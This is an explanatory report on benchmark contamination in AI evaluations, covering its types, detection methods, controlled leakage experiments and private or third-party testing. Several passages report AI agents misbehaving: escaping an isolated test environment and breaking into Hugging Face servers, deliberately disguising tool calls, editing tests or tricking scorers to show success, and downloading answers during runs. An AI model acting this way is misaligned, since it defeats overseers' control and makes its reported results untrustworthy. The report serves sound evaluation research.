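Evaluators can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and set those items aside, but this misses items the model recognises as tests without saying so. Suppose the model makes such a remark on half of the items it recognises. Removing them leaves 65 of every 100 items, including 35 that it recognised, and the refusal rate on what remains is still 89.7%. The International Network warns that models may have such unspoken awareness and describes measuring it as an open research problem. It asks evaluators to report any awareness they observe and discuss how it might affect the results.

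A more direct check is to send the same requests with and without signs of a test, such as placeholder names or an implausibly tidy file system, and compare the model's behaviour. If the refusal rate is the same in both versions, those cues probably do not affect that result, even if the model remarks that the task looks artificial. However, evaluators can only vary the cues they have thought of, and a model may respond to others. Where privacy rules allow, they can also compare test logs with logs from real use, but real users rarely make the same requests as those in a benchmark, so a difference in behaviour may have other causes.

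## What contamination is and how it is detected

A model can also pass a test because it saw the answers during training. Suppose someone posts the bank's 500 fee questions online with their answers, and a developer collects the page as training text. The model may then score 95% by recalling the page, and its score would look the same as if it had applied the fee rules to each question.

Contamination occurs when a model gets information about a benchmark's answers by a route other than the ability being tested. Whether prior exposure counts therefore depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Reading the bank's published price list is a legitimate way for a model to learn the fees if the bank wants to test whether the model knows them. It is contamination if the bank wants to test whether the model can find a fee in an unfamiliar document, because a model that has memorised the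 list can skip the search. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) likewise counts prior access as contamination only when it lets a system bypass the claimed ability.

### Five routes to an answer

Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by whether the information reaches the model through training or during the test. They further divide contamination through training by what the information is about. This gives five types, ordered so that the usual remedy for one type does not remove the next.

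| Type | What reaches the model | A remedy that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item itself, in any form | Filtering out exact copies, if someone has reworded the item |
| Derivative | The document behind the item | Keeping the test private |
| Temporal | The later outcome | Checking where the item's sources came from |
| Distributional | The general pattern | Writing new items after training ends |
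| Acquired | The answer, during the run | Any control on the training data |

Suppose a test describes patients with rare diseases and asks which gene is responsible. If the questions appear on a public website and end up in the training data, the contamination is direct. The test's developers could prevent this by keeping the questions private. But if they wrote the questions from published case reports, the training data may still include those reports, which would be derivative contamination.

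The developers might then use only evidence from before 2020 and ask the model to predict a gene that researchers identified in 2023. In temporal contamination, a model trained in 2025 has probably read about the discovery, so it can recall the gene rather than predict it. Writing new cases after the model's training ended would rule that out, but if the cases follow a familiar template, the model may still answer correctly by relying on the pattern. This is called distributional contamination, and Angulo and colleagues cite research on it in which models did well on new mathematics word problems but often failed when the names or numbers changed.

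Acquired contamination happens when the model gets the answer during the test. The answer may already be in the test environment, as when a coding agent finds the official fix in a project's version history. An agent with internet access may find the benchmark and its answers online, even if they were published after the agent was trained. In the extreme case, an agent breaks out of its isolated environment. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 during a test of hacking ability, and then broke into Hugging Face's servers.

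### Cases near the boundary

A paraphrased or translated item can be hard to classify, because the training data contains none of its original wording. Angulo and colleagues ask whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. For such an item it would have, so the contamination is direct. Privacy would not have helped a new medical exam built from published case reports, because the reports were public before the exam existed. That exam has derivative contamination from the start if it is presented as a test of diagnosis, but there is no problem if it is presented only as a test of knowledge of the medical literature.

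Developers can also optimise for a benchmark without seeing its test items. They might generate thousands of similar problems, train the model on the answer format, or guess what the grader rewards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and reserves "benchleaking" for cases where test items enter the training data. Training on similar problems may be ordinary teaching, since practising school mathematics can make a model better at it. Angulo and colleagues classify such training as distributional contamination if the model learns a pattern that replaces the intended reasoning.

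To check for contamination, an evaluator can change details of the test items, such as names and numbers, without changing the ability they require. The evaluator chooses these changes before scoring, then reports scores on both the original and changed items. A drop in score larger than chance would explain is evidence of contamination but not proof, since the changes may have made the items harder.

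Tricking the scorer is a separate problem from contamination. An agent that edits the tests to report success has changed what the scorer does with its answer, and a better scorer helps against this. Copying the official fix is contamination because it gives the agent information about the answer, and isolating the agent helps against it.

Both problems can occur in one run. In the July incident, agents used the benchmark's published code to work out how it generated its answers, which is acquisition. Independent investigators concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer, whereas OpenAI had first described it as a search for solutions.

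### Looking for copied text

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data. Evaluators usually split each test item into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and look for the same runs in the training text. The question "Which planet takes the least time to go round the Sun?" has 11 words, so it contains seven runs of five words. If all seven appear together on a page in the training data, the model was almost certainly trained on the question.

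This method requires access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have. It also misses reworded questions. For example, "Name the planet with the shortest year" shares no five-word sequence with the original. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which rephrased test items evaded such filters, and training on them raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level on the benchmarks.

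An evaluator who doesn't have the training data can give the model the first half of an item and ask it to write the rest. If the model reproduces an unusual second half word for word, it has probably seen the item. This method assumes that the second half can't be guessed from the first, which is not true of formulaic questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* likewise objects that supplying part of the question leaves room for other explanations. A model may also have learned an item well enough to answer it without being able to recite it.

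### Looking at probabilities

Training on a text usually makes the text more probable to the model, so an unusually low loss on test items can be a sign of exposure. But a simple sentence has a low loss even if the model has never seen it. *Min-K% Prob (Detecting Pretraining Data)* describes a method that looks only at the least likely tokens, on the assumption that unfamiliar text contains some surprises and memorised text contains fewer. If E is the set of the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, the score is

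Min-K% = (1/|E|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens in E

Suppose a ten-token sentence has eight tokens with log-probabilities of −0.5 and two rare names with −7 and −9. With K = 20, the score is the average for the two names, −8. If training on the sentence raises the names to −2 and −3, the score becomes −2.5. The average over all ten tokens changes much less, from −2.0 to −0.9.

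Evaluators still need to know what score to expect from unseen text of the same kind. A sentence with no rare words can score −2.5 even if the model never saw it, and a test item can score −8 even if the model saw a paraphrase of it. Like likelihood scoring, the method does not work with many commercial models.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for a threshold by using the order of a benchmark's items. Benchmark files list their items in a fixed order, which for many benchmarks has no meaning. A model that was not trained on such a file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. The test has four steps.

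1. Join all the items in their published order and compute the log-probability the model assigns to the whole text.
2. Shuffle the items and compute the log-probability again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Count how many shuffled versions are at least as probable as the published one.

The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as probable) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If the published order beats all 999 shuffles, p is 0.001. Oren and colleagues show that, for an unexposed model, the published order is equally likely to take any rank among the shuffles, so a cutoff of 0.001 will falsely flag at most one such model in a thousand. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), an early application of the test, used that cutoff on several multilingual benchmarks and flagged the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral, but not Gemma's base model.

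The guarantee holds only if the published order is arbitrary. If a file runs from easy to hard or groups its questions by topic, a model may assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one, even if it never trained on the file. A developer can also defeat the test by shuffling the items before training. Because the test covers the whole file, it cannot show which items the model memorized or whether they raised its score.

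Benchmark developers can prepare for detection before they release a benchmark. *DyePack*, by Cheng, Wang and colleagues, mixes marked items into the test data and gives each kind of mark a randomly chosen target answer. A model that has not seen the data can match the targets only by chance. With eight kinds of mark and four possible answers each, for example, it would match six or more targets about 0.4% of the time. This calculation gives an exact false-positive rate, and the method requires only the model's answers. However, it cannot be used for benchmarks that are already public without marks.

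### Freshly written twins

Another approach measures the effect of memorization on accuracy instead of looking for memorization directly. The evaluator writes new items that match the original ones in topic, format and difficulty, then compares the model's accuracy on the two sets. A model with the intended ability should do about equally well on both.

Suppose a model gets 84% of 1,000 old items right and 78% of 1,000 new ones. Because the items differ, the evaluator can't pair them. The standard error of the gap is √(0.84 × 0.16/1000 + 0.78 × 0.22/1000), or about 1.7 points, so the 6-point drop is unlikely to be chance. It could still mean the new items are harder. Testing a model that was finished before the old benchmark came out would help, because direct contamination can't explain a drop in that model's score.

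The method doesn't need training data or probabilities, so it works on any model. It doesn't distinguish direct from distributional contamination, because either can produce a drop. It can also miss contamination if training on the old items improves the model's answers to similar new ones.

### How reasoning training hides the traces

Most of these methods date from when developers mainly trained models to predict text. Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning, in which they write out solutions and receive rewards for correct answers. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) tests whether ten detection methods still work after this stage.

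Wang and colleagues randomly chose half of the questions in each of six mathematics and science benchmarks. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions to those questions, along with clean training examples. Detectors then had to tell the exposed half from the other half. The researchers measured success with the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random exposed question as more suspicious than a random unexposed one. A perfect detector scores 100% and guessing scores 50%.

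The table shows average scores on the six benchmarks and the average AUROC of three detectors that use loss or token probabilities, one of them Min-K%.

| Training | Benchmark score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean examples | 38.4% | |
| Clean examples, then reinforcement learning | 40.5% | |
| Clean examples and test questions | 47.2% | 73% |
| Clean examples and test questions, then reinforcement learning | 45.5% | 58% |

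Reinforcement learning on clean data brought the detectors much closer to guessing but left most of the gain from contamination in place. Wang and colleagues report a remaining gain of 7.1 points, but they compare the final model with a clean model that had no reinforcement learning. The gain is 5.0 points when the clean model also had reinforcement learning. The three detectors fell to about 50% after longer reinforcement learning (156 steps). A stronger detector, which assumes access to data like the training data, fell from 89% to 80% after the shorter training.

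The model's scores stayed high, so it had not forgotten the questions. The detectors kept working when Wang and colleagues continued ordinary training on clean examples, so extra training was not enough to hide the questions.

They trace the effect to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning algorithms. The algorithm compares each token's new probability with its old one and ignores updates that would push the ratio past a set limit. According to their analysis, clipping makes correct solutions gain more probability on unexposed questions than on exposed ones, which closes the gap that detectors rely on. The analysis simplifies the training process, but an experiment supports it. Reinforcement learning lowered one detector's AUROC by 14.2 points with clipping and by 2.2 points without it.

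Contamination can be even harder to detect when it happens at the end of training. Wang and colleagues took finished reasoning models and trained them on test questions with full written reasoning. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, rose from an average score of 48.4% to 60.1%, yet almost all the detectors performed at about chance. The contaminated models had also become more confident on similar questions they had not seen. In addition, an evaluator has only the questions and answers, not the reasoning the developer trained on. These experiments used models of up to 14 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in much larger models is uncertain.

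Test questions can also enter the training data during reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this stage rewards correct results and does not train the model to reproduce a given text, so low loss is a poor signal of contamination. Its detector, Self-Critique, compares the model's reasoning when it first answers a question with its reasoning when it critiques that answer. The two differ more on clean questions than on contaminated ones.

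### Base models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a November 2026 study by researchers from Xinxu AI and the research group GAIR, found much plainer evidence in base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as chat assistants. The researchers tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks.

The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. A base model will normally continue in the same format with more questions. They checked whether those questions matched other items in the benchmark's test set. Unlike in the first-half method, the prompt in this continuation probe contains no part of the items they were looking for.

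An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, all of its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer in one place. Capitalization and spacing could differ, but paraphrases did not count. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, not just write a program that passed the tests.

After solving one HumanEval problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base model wrote out the next four in order. It also reproduced a typo, "examble", from the original file.

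| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model is unlikely to produce hundreds of complete items unless it trained on them. WinoGrande is an exception because its items come in pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers. A model that sees one sentence can often write the other, which explains why all four models have similar match rates on WinoGrande. The researchers do not treat these matches as leakage. Matches on other benchmarks do not show how the items got into the training data, so they are not evidence that a developer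 put them there on purpose.

#### When the probe finds nothing

The researchers note that a result of 0% does not show that a model is uncontaminated. The model may have learned an item without reproducing it, or may reproduce it only after a different prompt. A model trained on paraphrases would also score 0%, because the strict rule does not count paraphrases.

The strict rule, which counts a question as contaminated only if the model reproduces both the question and its reference solution, can miss a lot of contamination. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval, with more tests and its own reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions but reproduced both question and reference solution for only 6.1%, so the rule treats nearly all of them as clean.

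The limit on output length also affects the results. The researchers let models write up to 4,096 tokens on GPQA-Main but only 256 on MMLU, which leaves room for far fewer further questions. ERNIE's 6.9% on MMLU and 34.6% on GPQA-Main therefore do not show that it had seen less of MMLU than of GPQA-Main. Comparisons between models on the same benchmark are safer because all four had the same limit.

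### The Anti-Hack score

To measure how much of a score depends on leaked items, the researchers mark every leaked item wrong and keep the number of items the same:

Anti-Hack = (1/n) × Σ sᵢ(1 − ℓᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the score on item i in a normal run, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the probe found that item and 0 if not.

| Model | Original average | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
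| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE's fall from first to last shows how much of its lead came from items it could recite, but not that it is the weakest of the four models. A model may be able to solve an item it has also memorised, and the Anti-Hack score does not count that ability.

OpenBookQA, a set of 500 elementary science questions, shows the problem. ERNIE answered 493 correctly, and the probe identified 427 of the 500 as leaked. ERNIE answered 71 of the other 73 correctly. Its Anti-Hack score is therefore 71 out of 500, or 14.2%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. If the evaluator also drops the leaked items from the denominator, the score is 71 out of 73, or 97.3%.

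| Benchmark | ERNIE's original score | Anti-Hack score | Score on items the probe did not find |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97.3% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50.2% |

The GPQA-Main result is the strongest sign that leakage helped. ERNIE got about 76% of the leaked items right and 50% of the rest, while the other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the full benchmark. The simplest explanation is that ERNIE memorized some answers and is otherwise about as good as the others, though the leaked items could also be easier.

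If leaked items were dropped from all 20 benchmarks, ERNIE would average about 84 and stay in first place. That figure is probably too high, because the remaining items include many that ERNIE may have memorised but the probe did not count as leaked, such as nearly all of HumanEval+. On HumanEval itself, only six items remain, too few to support any conclusion. The reversal in the ranking therefore depends on giving leaked items zero credit, and the data are not sufficient to determine ERNIE's rank.

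The Anti-Hack score also penalises models for WinoGrande matches, which the researchers do not consider leakage. These matches account for about 0.5 of the 1.5 points DeepSeek's average loses. The score is more useful as a warning that a result depends on recited items than as an estimate of ability.

### Agents that follow hidden rules

Finished models rarely continue into the next test question, so evidence of contamination in them has to come from elsewhere. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an R40 Research report on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an agent model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In 23.3% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, the model stated rules that exist only in the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the R40 researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro still followed the original rule.

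*Benchleaking* repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0, using a language model to flag possible hidden rules. Its rates count tasks rather than attempts, so they aren't directly comparable with the 23.3%.

| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the task normally | 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

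In the second setting, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning so that the model would list its instructions. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and doesn't limit how high or low each voice may go. K3.1 Pro listed the exact ranges that the hidden test checks for all four voices.

A model could guess some rules, since textbooks give typical ranges for choral voices, and the judge may flag a rule by mistake. Kimi K3's results give a rough estimate of how often these things happen. K3.1 Pro's rates are far higher, so exposure to the tests is the likelier explanation, though the experiment doesn't show how it occurred. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Nobody has established how much of that score depends on hidden rules.

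Logs can show this kind of recall, as well as an agent searching for answers during a run. They are less reliable if an agent escapes its environment. Investigators of the July incident estimated that over 7% of the transcripts they studied contained tool calls that agents had deliberately disguised. Angulo and colleagues therefore recommend also monitoring the environment's boundary from outside.

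*Benchleaking* also tests agents on MaxxBench, a set of 89 software tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE with changed requirements or starting code. A modified task might require lowercase filenames. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

The researchers interpret these drops as a sign of benchmaxxing. But the modified tasks may also be harder. The two models lost similar amounts (13.3 and 15.8 points), as would be expected if difficulty explained the whole drop. Running an agent that predates DeepSWE on both sets of tasks would help show how much of the drop comes from difficulty.

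## How much contamination changes scores and what limits it

Evidence that a model trained on test items does not show how many points it gained from them. Suppose the bank's fee questions leak and a model then scores 95% on them. If it would have scored 93% anyway, the leak hardly matters. If it would have scored 50%, the 95% is almost worthless. A detector could give the same result in both cases, because it looks only for exposure. Measuring the effect takes a comparison with a counterfactual:

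effect of exposure = S(m) − S(m₀)

Here m is the model as it is, and m₀ is the same model trained in the same way without the leaked information.

For a finished commercial model, S(m₀) usually cannot be measured, because m₀ does not exist and training it could cost as much as training m did. Comparing the model's results on leaked and unleaked items is a poor substitute, since the items that leak may be easier or better known. *Excess Separability* (2026) also credits Magar and Schwartz with finding that memorisation (the model has stored the item) can occur without exploitation (the stored item changes its answer).

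Researchers can get round the problem by creating the exposure themselves, in models cheap enough to train more than once.

### Training on up to 3,162 copies of a test

In January 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues published such an experiment. They trained language models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, using a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies. The copies replaced web text, so all models of a given size trained on the same amount of text. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and 21% of the smallest's.

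Scores stayed close to those of clean models when the training data contained ten or fewer copies of the test set, but jumped to near their maximum at about 100 copies. In almost every model, a single copy was enough to lower the loss on the test set below the level that the researchers estimated unlimited training on clean text could reach. That estimate extrapolates from five small models. Even so, a detector based on loss could flag a model whose score had not changed.

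The contaminated models got their high scores by recitation. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems without changing the numbers, or changed only the numbers, these models did no better than clean ones, which solved at most 0.04% of the problems, or two in 5,000.

Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 also exposed the recitation. It roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models and cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. Suppose a model gives each memorised token a probability of 0.99. At temperature 0 it recites the whole solution. At temperature 1 it reproduces a 100-token solution without error 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. In the measured results, the largest model's accuracy with 316 copies likewise fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400. A model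 that can do the mathematics might recover from an error, so a higher temperature would probably reveal less about a stronger model.

### Teaching a model one fact per task

In *LeakScale* (September 2026), Singh leaked single facts instead of whole solutions. Each task shows an arbitrary key and four possible values, and a private list determines which value belongs to that key. For example, a Python task might ask for a function that keeps records above a threshold of 3, 5, 7 or 9, without indicating which threshold is right. Singh ran the program for every option beforehand and kept only tasks where exactly one option passed every hidden test. A model that has not seen the list can only guess, so it should score 25%.

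The experiment covers 2,048 task families, half in SQL (a database language) and half in Python. For each model and language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a finished model. He trained adapter A on the answers for half of the families and adapter B on the answers for the other half. Each family therefore has an exposed score from the adapter trained on its answers and an unexposed score from the other adapter, which stands in for S(m₀).

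The table shows the exposed score minus the unexposed score, in percentage points. The renamed version changes the names of tables, columns or data fields.

| Model and language | Original task | Paraphrased | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

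All twelve intervals exclude zero, but they don't account for variation between training runs because Singh trained each adapter only once. The gains are small considering that each fact appeared 64 times in training. A model that knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest would score k + (1 − k)/4, so a gain of 10.66 points corresponds to knowing about 14% of the answers, and a gain of 3.22 points to knowing about 4%. Singh scaled the adapters down to between 0.28 and 0.44 of their full strength. The gains in the table partly depend on that scaling, so the experiment is better evidence that exposure raises scores than of how much it typically raises them.

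### Why paraphrasing removed one gain and not the other

Schaeffer and colleagues' models lost all of their gain from contamination when the wording changed, while Singh's kept nearly all of theirs under paraphrase. Much of the difference comes from what the models had memorised. A MATH solution is a long text that the model has to reproduce from a familiar beginning, whereas LeakScale requires only one link between a key and a value. The key is the only text the model has to recognise, and paraphrasing doesn't change it, so the gain's survival under paraphrase follows almost directly from the design.

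The training stage differs too. Schaeffer and colleagues scattered their copies through the training of a new model, whereas Singh trained finished models on the facts, with no further training afterwards. Singh's models were also at least 20 times larger. Schaeffer's small models could solve almost no mathematics, so they could not adapt a memorised solution to new wording.

The two experiments differ in all these respects, so they cannot show which difference matters most. In *CleanScore*, an intermediate case, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned four finished models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 100 leaked problems from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, and kept another 100 problems as controls. Compared with the controls, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had not seen. These problems contain no arbitrary key, so transfer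 does not depend on one. Late training or greater ability probably explains the transfer, though the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Roughly 76% of the gain carried over, with an interval from 50% to 113%. One model, OLMo-2-1B, lost 34 points on the control problems in one run, so part of its apparent gain came from avoiding the damage that fine-tuning did elsewhere.

### How far the results extend to frontier models

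The number of copies needed to raise a score depends heavily on the type of test. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues leaked multiple-choice questions into the training of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). Four copies of each question raised a 350-million-parameter model's accuracy from 44.7% to 55.7%. Schaeffer and colleagues' model, which was nearly the same size and trained on a similar amount of text, needed about 100 copies for a large gain on MATH. A small shift in probability can change which option a model ranks highest, but reciting a solution takes many correct tokens in a row.

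Contamination raises scores more in larger models, but further training on clean text makes models forget it. When Bordt and colleagues trained models on the same 7 billion tokens, the gain from four copies of the test questions grew from 5 points at 124 million parameters to 20 points at 1.6 billion. They also varied the amount of text relative to the Chinchilla rule, a guideline for efficient training that recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. Twelve copies gave the smallest model 18 points at twice the recommended amount, but the gain was too small to measure at 15 times that amount. The larger OLMo-7B gained 17 points from four copies but lost 87% of that gain after 13% of its remaining training, leaving about 2 points. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with models of 1 and 2.7 billion parameters and also found substantial forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies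 remained significant.

A few stray copies of a benchmark early in training may have little effect on scores, because developers now train many models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule suggests. The effect may be larger for frontier models, which are much bigger, and for popular benchmarks, which can appear on many web pages. Exposure near the end of training also leaves little time for forgetting. LeakScale and CleanScore come closest to this late exposure, although their leaks were deliberate and concentrated.

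Frontier models do retain some benchmark material from training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Models that had seen a problem were also more likely to solve it. This suggests that contamination raises scores, but well-known problems may be both easier to memorize and easier to solve. None of the controlled experiments provides an estimate that an evaluator could subtract from a frontier model's score to correct for contamination.

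### Filtering the training data

Developers can most directly limit contamination from a public benchmark by deleting its items from their training data, but ordinary filters miss items with the same content in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) called these items semantic duplicates and searched for them throughout the post-training data of the open model Olmo 3. When they trained models on semantic duplicates at realistic rates, scores on other items in the same benchmark rose about as much as with exact copies, or more, but scores on related benchmarks did not rise.

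To find such duplicates, a developer has to compare the meaning of every training text with every test item, then decide which close matches are the same problem. A cautious developer might delete a lot of useful training text. That may be unnecessary, because Spiesberger and colleagues found no such gain from texts that were similar to test items but did not duplicate them. The larger drawback for people reading the scores is that outsiders can check the filtering only if the developer publishes the data.

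### Rewording and altering items

Evaluators can reword the test instead of changing the training data. This takes little effort, but the CleanScore results show that it may achieve little. If scores rise by 25 points on leaked problems and by 19 on their paraphrases, comparing the two reveals only 6 points of contamination. For StableLM-2-1.6B, one of the four models, scores rose more on the paraphrases than on the originals, so the comparison would have suggested no contamination.

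Multiple-choice items have an additional weakness because a model can learn the text of the correct option and choose it even when the question is reworded. When Opoku and Banahene leaked ARC questions together with the text of the correct option, the same model gained 49 points on the originals and 51 on versions with a reworded question and unchanged options. Rewording the options too cut the gain to about 20 points.

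Sun and colleagues (2025, cited in Opoku and Banahene) tested twenty ways of updating a benchmark. None of those that preserved an item's meaning made a significant difference on every benchmark. Changing an item's numbers so that its answer also changes should be more effective against recitation, as it was on MATH.

Altering an item may also change its difficulty. In an analysis by Xiao and Cheng (2026), clean models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased HellaSwag items than on the originals. To correct for this, Opoku and Banahene wrote private problems in several wordings and measured how much rewording alone affected each model. This correction requires writing many private problems. With 200 GSM8K problems and 60 private controls, their strictest rule detected a planted 10-point advantage in only 5% of simulated audits. With 800 problems and 200 controls, it detected the advantage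 in 58%.

### Fresh items and drift in difficulty

Items written after a model's training ended cannot have been in its training data. LiveCodeBench keeps adding recent programming problems, and Buchanan and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their proposal to make every benchmark release a numbered dataset with a public record of changes. New items do not help when they follow a template the model has already learned, and someone has to keep producing and checking them.

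Another drawback is that scores from different editions are not directly comparable. Suppose one model scores 70% on the 2025 edition of a test and another scores 74% on the 2026 edition. The second model may be better, or the new items may be easier. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends running the same systems on both editions as anchors, and treating the two sets of results as separate if this isn't done. If an anchor scores 60% on the old edition and 66% on the new one, the second model's 4-point lead may well come from easier items.

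A new edition can affect strong and weak models differently, so subtracting the anchor's 6 points from every new score would be too simple. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take people. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compared seven systems on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of this measure and found a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale. If one system's time horizon was twice another's on version 1.0, it would therefore be about 2.3 times the other's on version 1.1. The paper recommends choosing anchors from different model families and from across the range of scores.

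Contamination can also distort the anchors' scores. If an anchor was trained on the old edition, its score on that edition is too high, and the new edition will look harder than it is. A model finished before the old edition came out would be a safer anchor.

### Items that others can check and items that stay clean

Keeping the test items secret avoids direct exposure without constant rewriting, but it prevents none of the other four routes of contamination that Angulo and colleagues distinguish. The items can also stop being secret, because an evaluator testing a model that runs on its provider's servers has to send it the questions and trust the provider not to keep them for training.

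The main drawback of keeping a test private is that outsiders cannot look for mistakes. Users of Terminal-Bench 2.0 reported many of its defective tasks because they could read them, and Berriche and colleagues could check suspicious answer keys because the benchmarks were public. Readers of a private test's results have to trust that its owner found such errors. The owner may also have an interest in the result. The Decoder reports that OpenAI is building its own non-public tests, and notes that declaring a public benchmark contaminated could have a strategic benefit, because contamination may make rivals' models look better.

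OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that frontier models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a software benchmark. Anyone can inspect those tasks, but the scores alone do not show how much of the rise came from better programming and how much from exposure to the tasks.

One compromise is to publish a random sample of the items and keep the rest private. Outsiders can then check the public items for bad questions and grading errors. Because the split is random, the two parts should be about equally hard, so a public score that is higher by more than chance would explain suggests contamination.

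The gap between public and private scores can still understate the effect of contamination, because the gains that Spiesberger and colleagues found spread to unseen items of the same benchmark. Training on the public sample could therefore raise the private score too, without improving ability elsewhere as much. Publishing a sample does not prove that the private items are free of errors, but a careful audit of a random sample gives a fair estimate of how common errors are.

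#### A third party that runs the test

Another compromise is to keep the test items with an organisation that neither builds the models nor sells the test. NIST launched such a programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Under its road map (NIST, 2026), data providers submit a private dataset with a task, and developers volunteer models. NIST tests the models on the dataset using common metrics and scoring, and publishes each model's scores with measures of uncertainty.

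The programme started with three tests, all combining text and images, and results from one model. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), 10,000 on checking variants in human genomes, and 3,000 on recognising public safety events. NIST plans to expand in four phases to hundreds of tasks, domains and datasets, at a pace that depends on its capacity and how many organisations take part.

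Unlike a developer's own private benchmark, AITE gives competing developers a shared test that none of them can train on. Readers still have to trust that NIST and the data providers checked the items. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can stay away. The bank would also learn little about fee questions from a test on quantum dots. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that results on these few tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones.

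Sometimes the model is a trade secret and the test data is confidential, so neither side can share with the other. ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government technology, reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is working with the organisation OpenMined on evaluations in which data, models or benchmarks stay private.

### Answers found during a run

These controls on training data and test items don't stop an agent from looking up an answer while it works. CAISI searched the logs of its own past evaluations for this and other forms of cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report that at least 0.3% of logs from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench and 0.1% of those from SWE-bench Verified show an agent succeeding by finding the solution. These are lower limits because the search may have missed some cases. On CVE-Bench, agents tricked the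 scorer in at least 4.8% of logs.

Such low rates hardly change an average, but they can still distort a comparison if only some models cheat. On Cybench, CAISI researchers found successful lookups only by OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, two of the more capable agents in the logs. They had downloaded walkthroughs of the original competitions. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 fetched a newer version of the software it was supposed to repair. Attempts to cheat failed much more often than they succeeded, so the rates could rise as agents improve.

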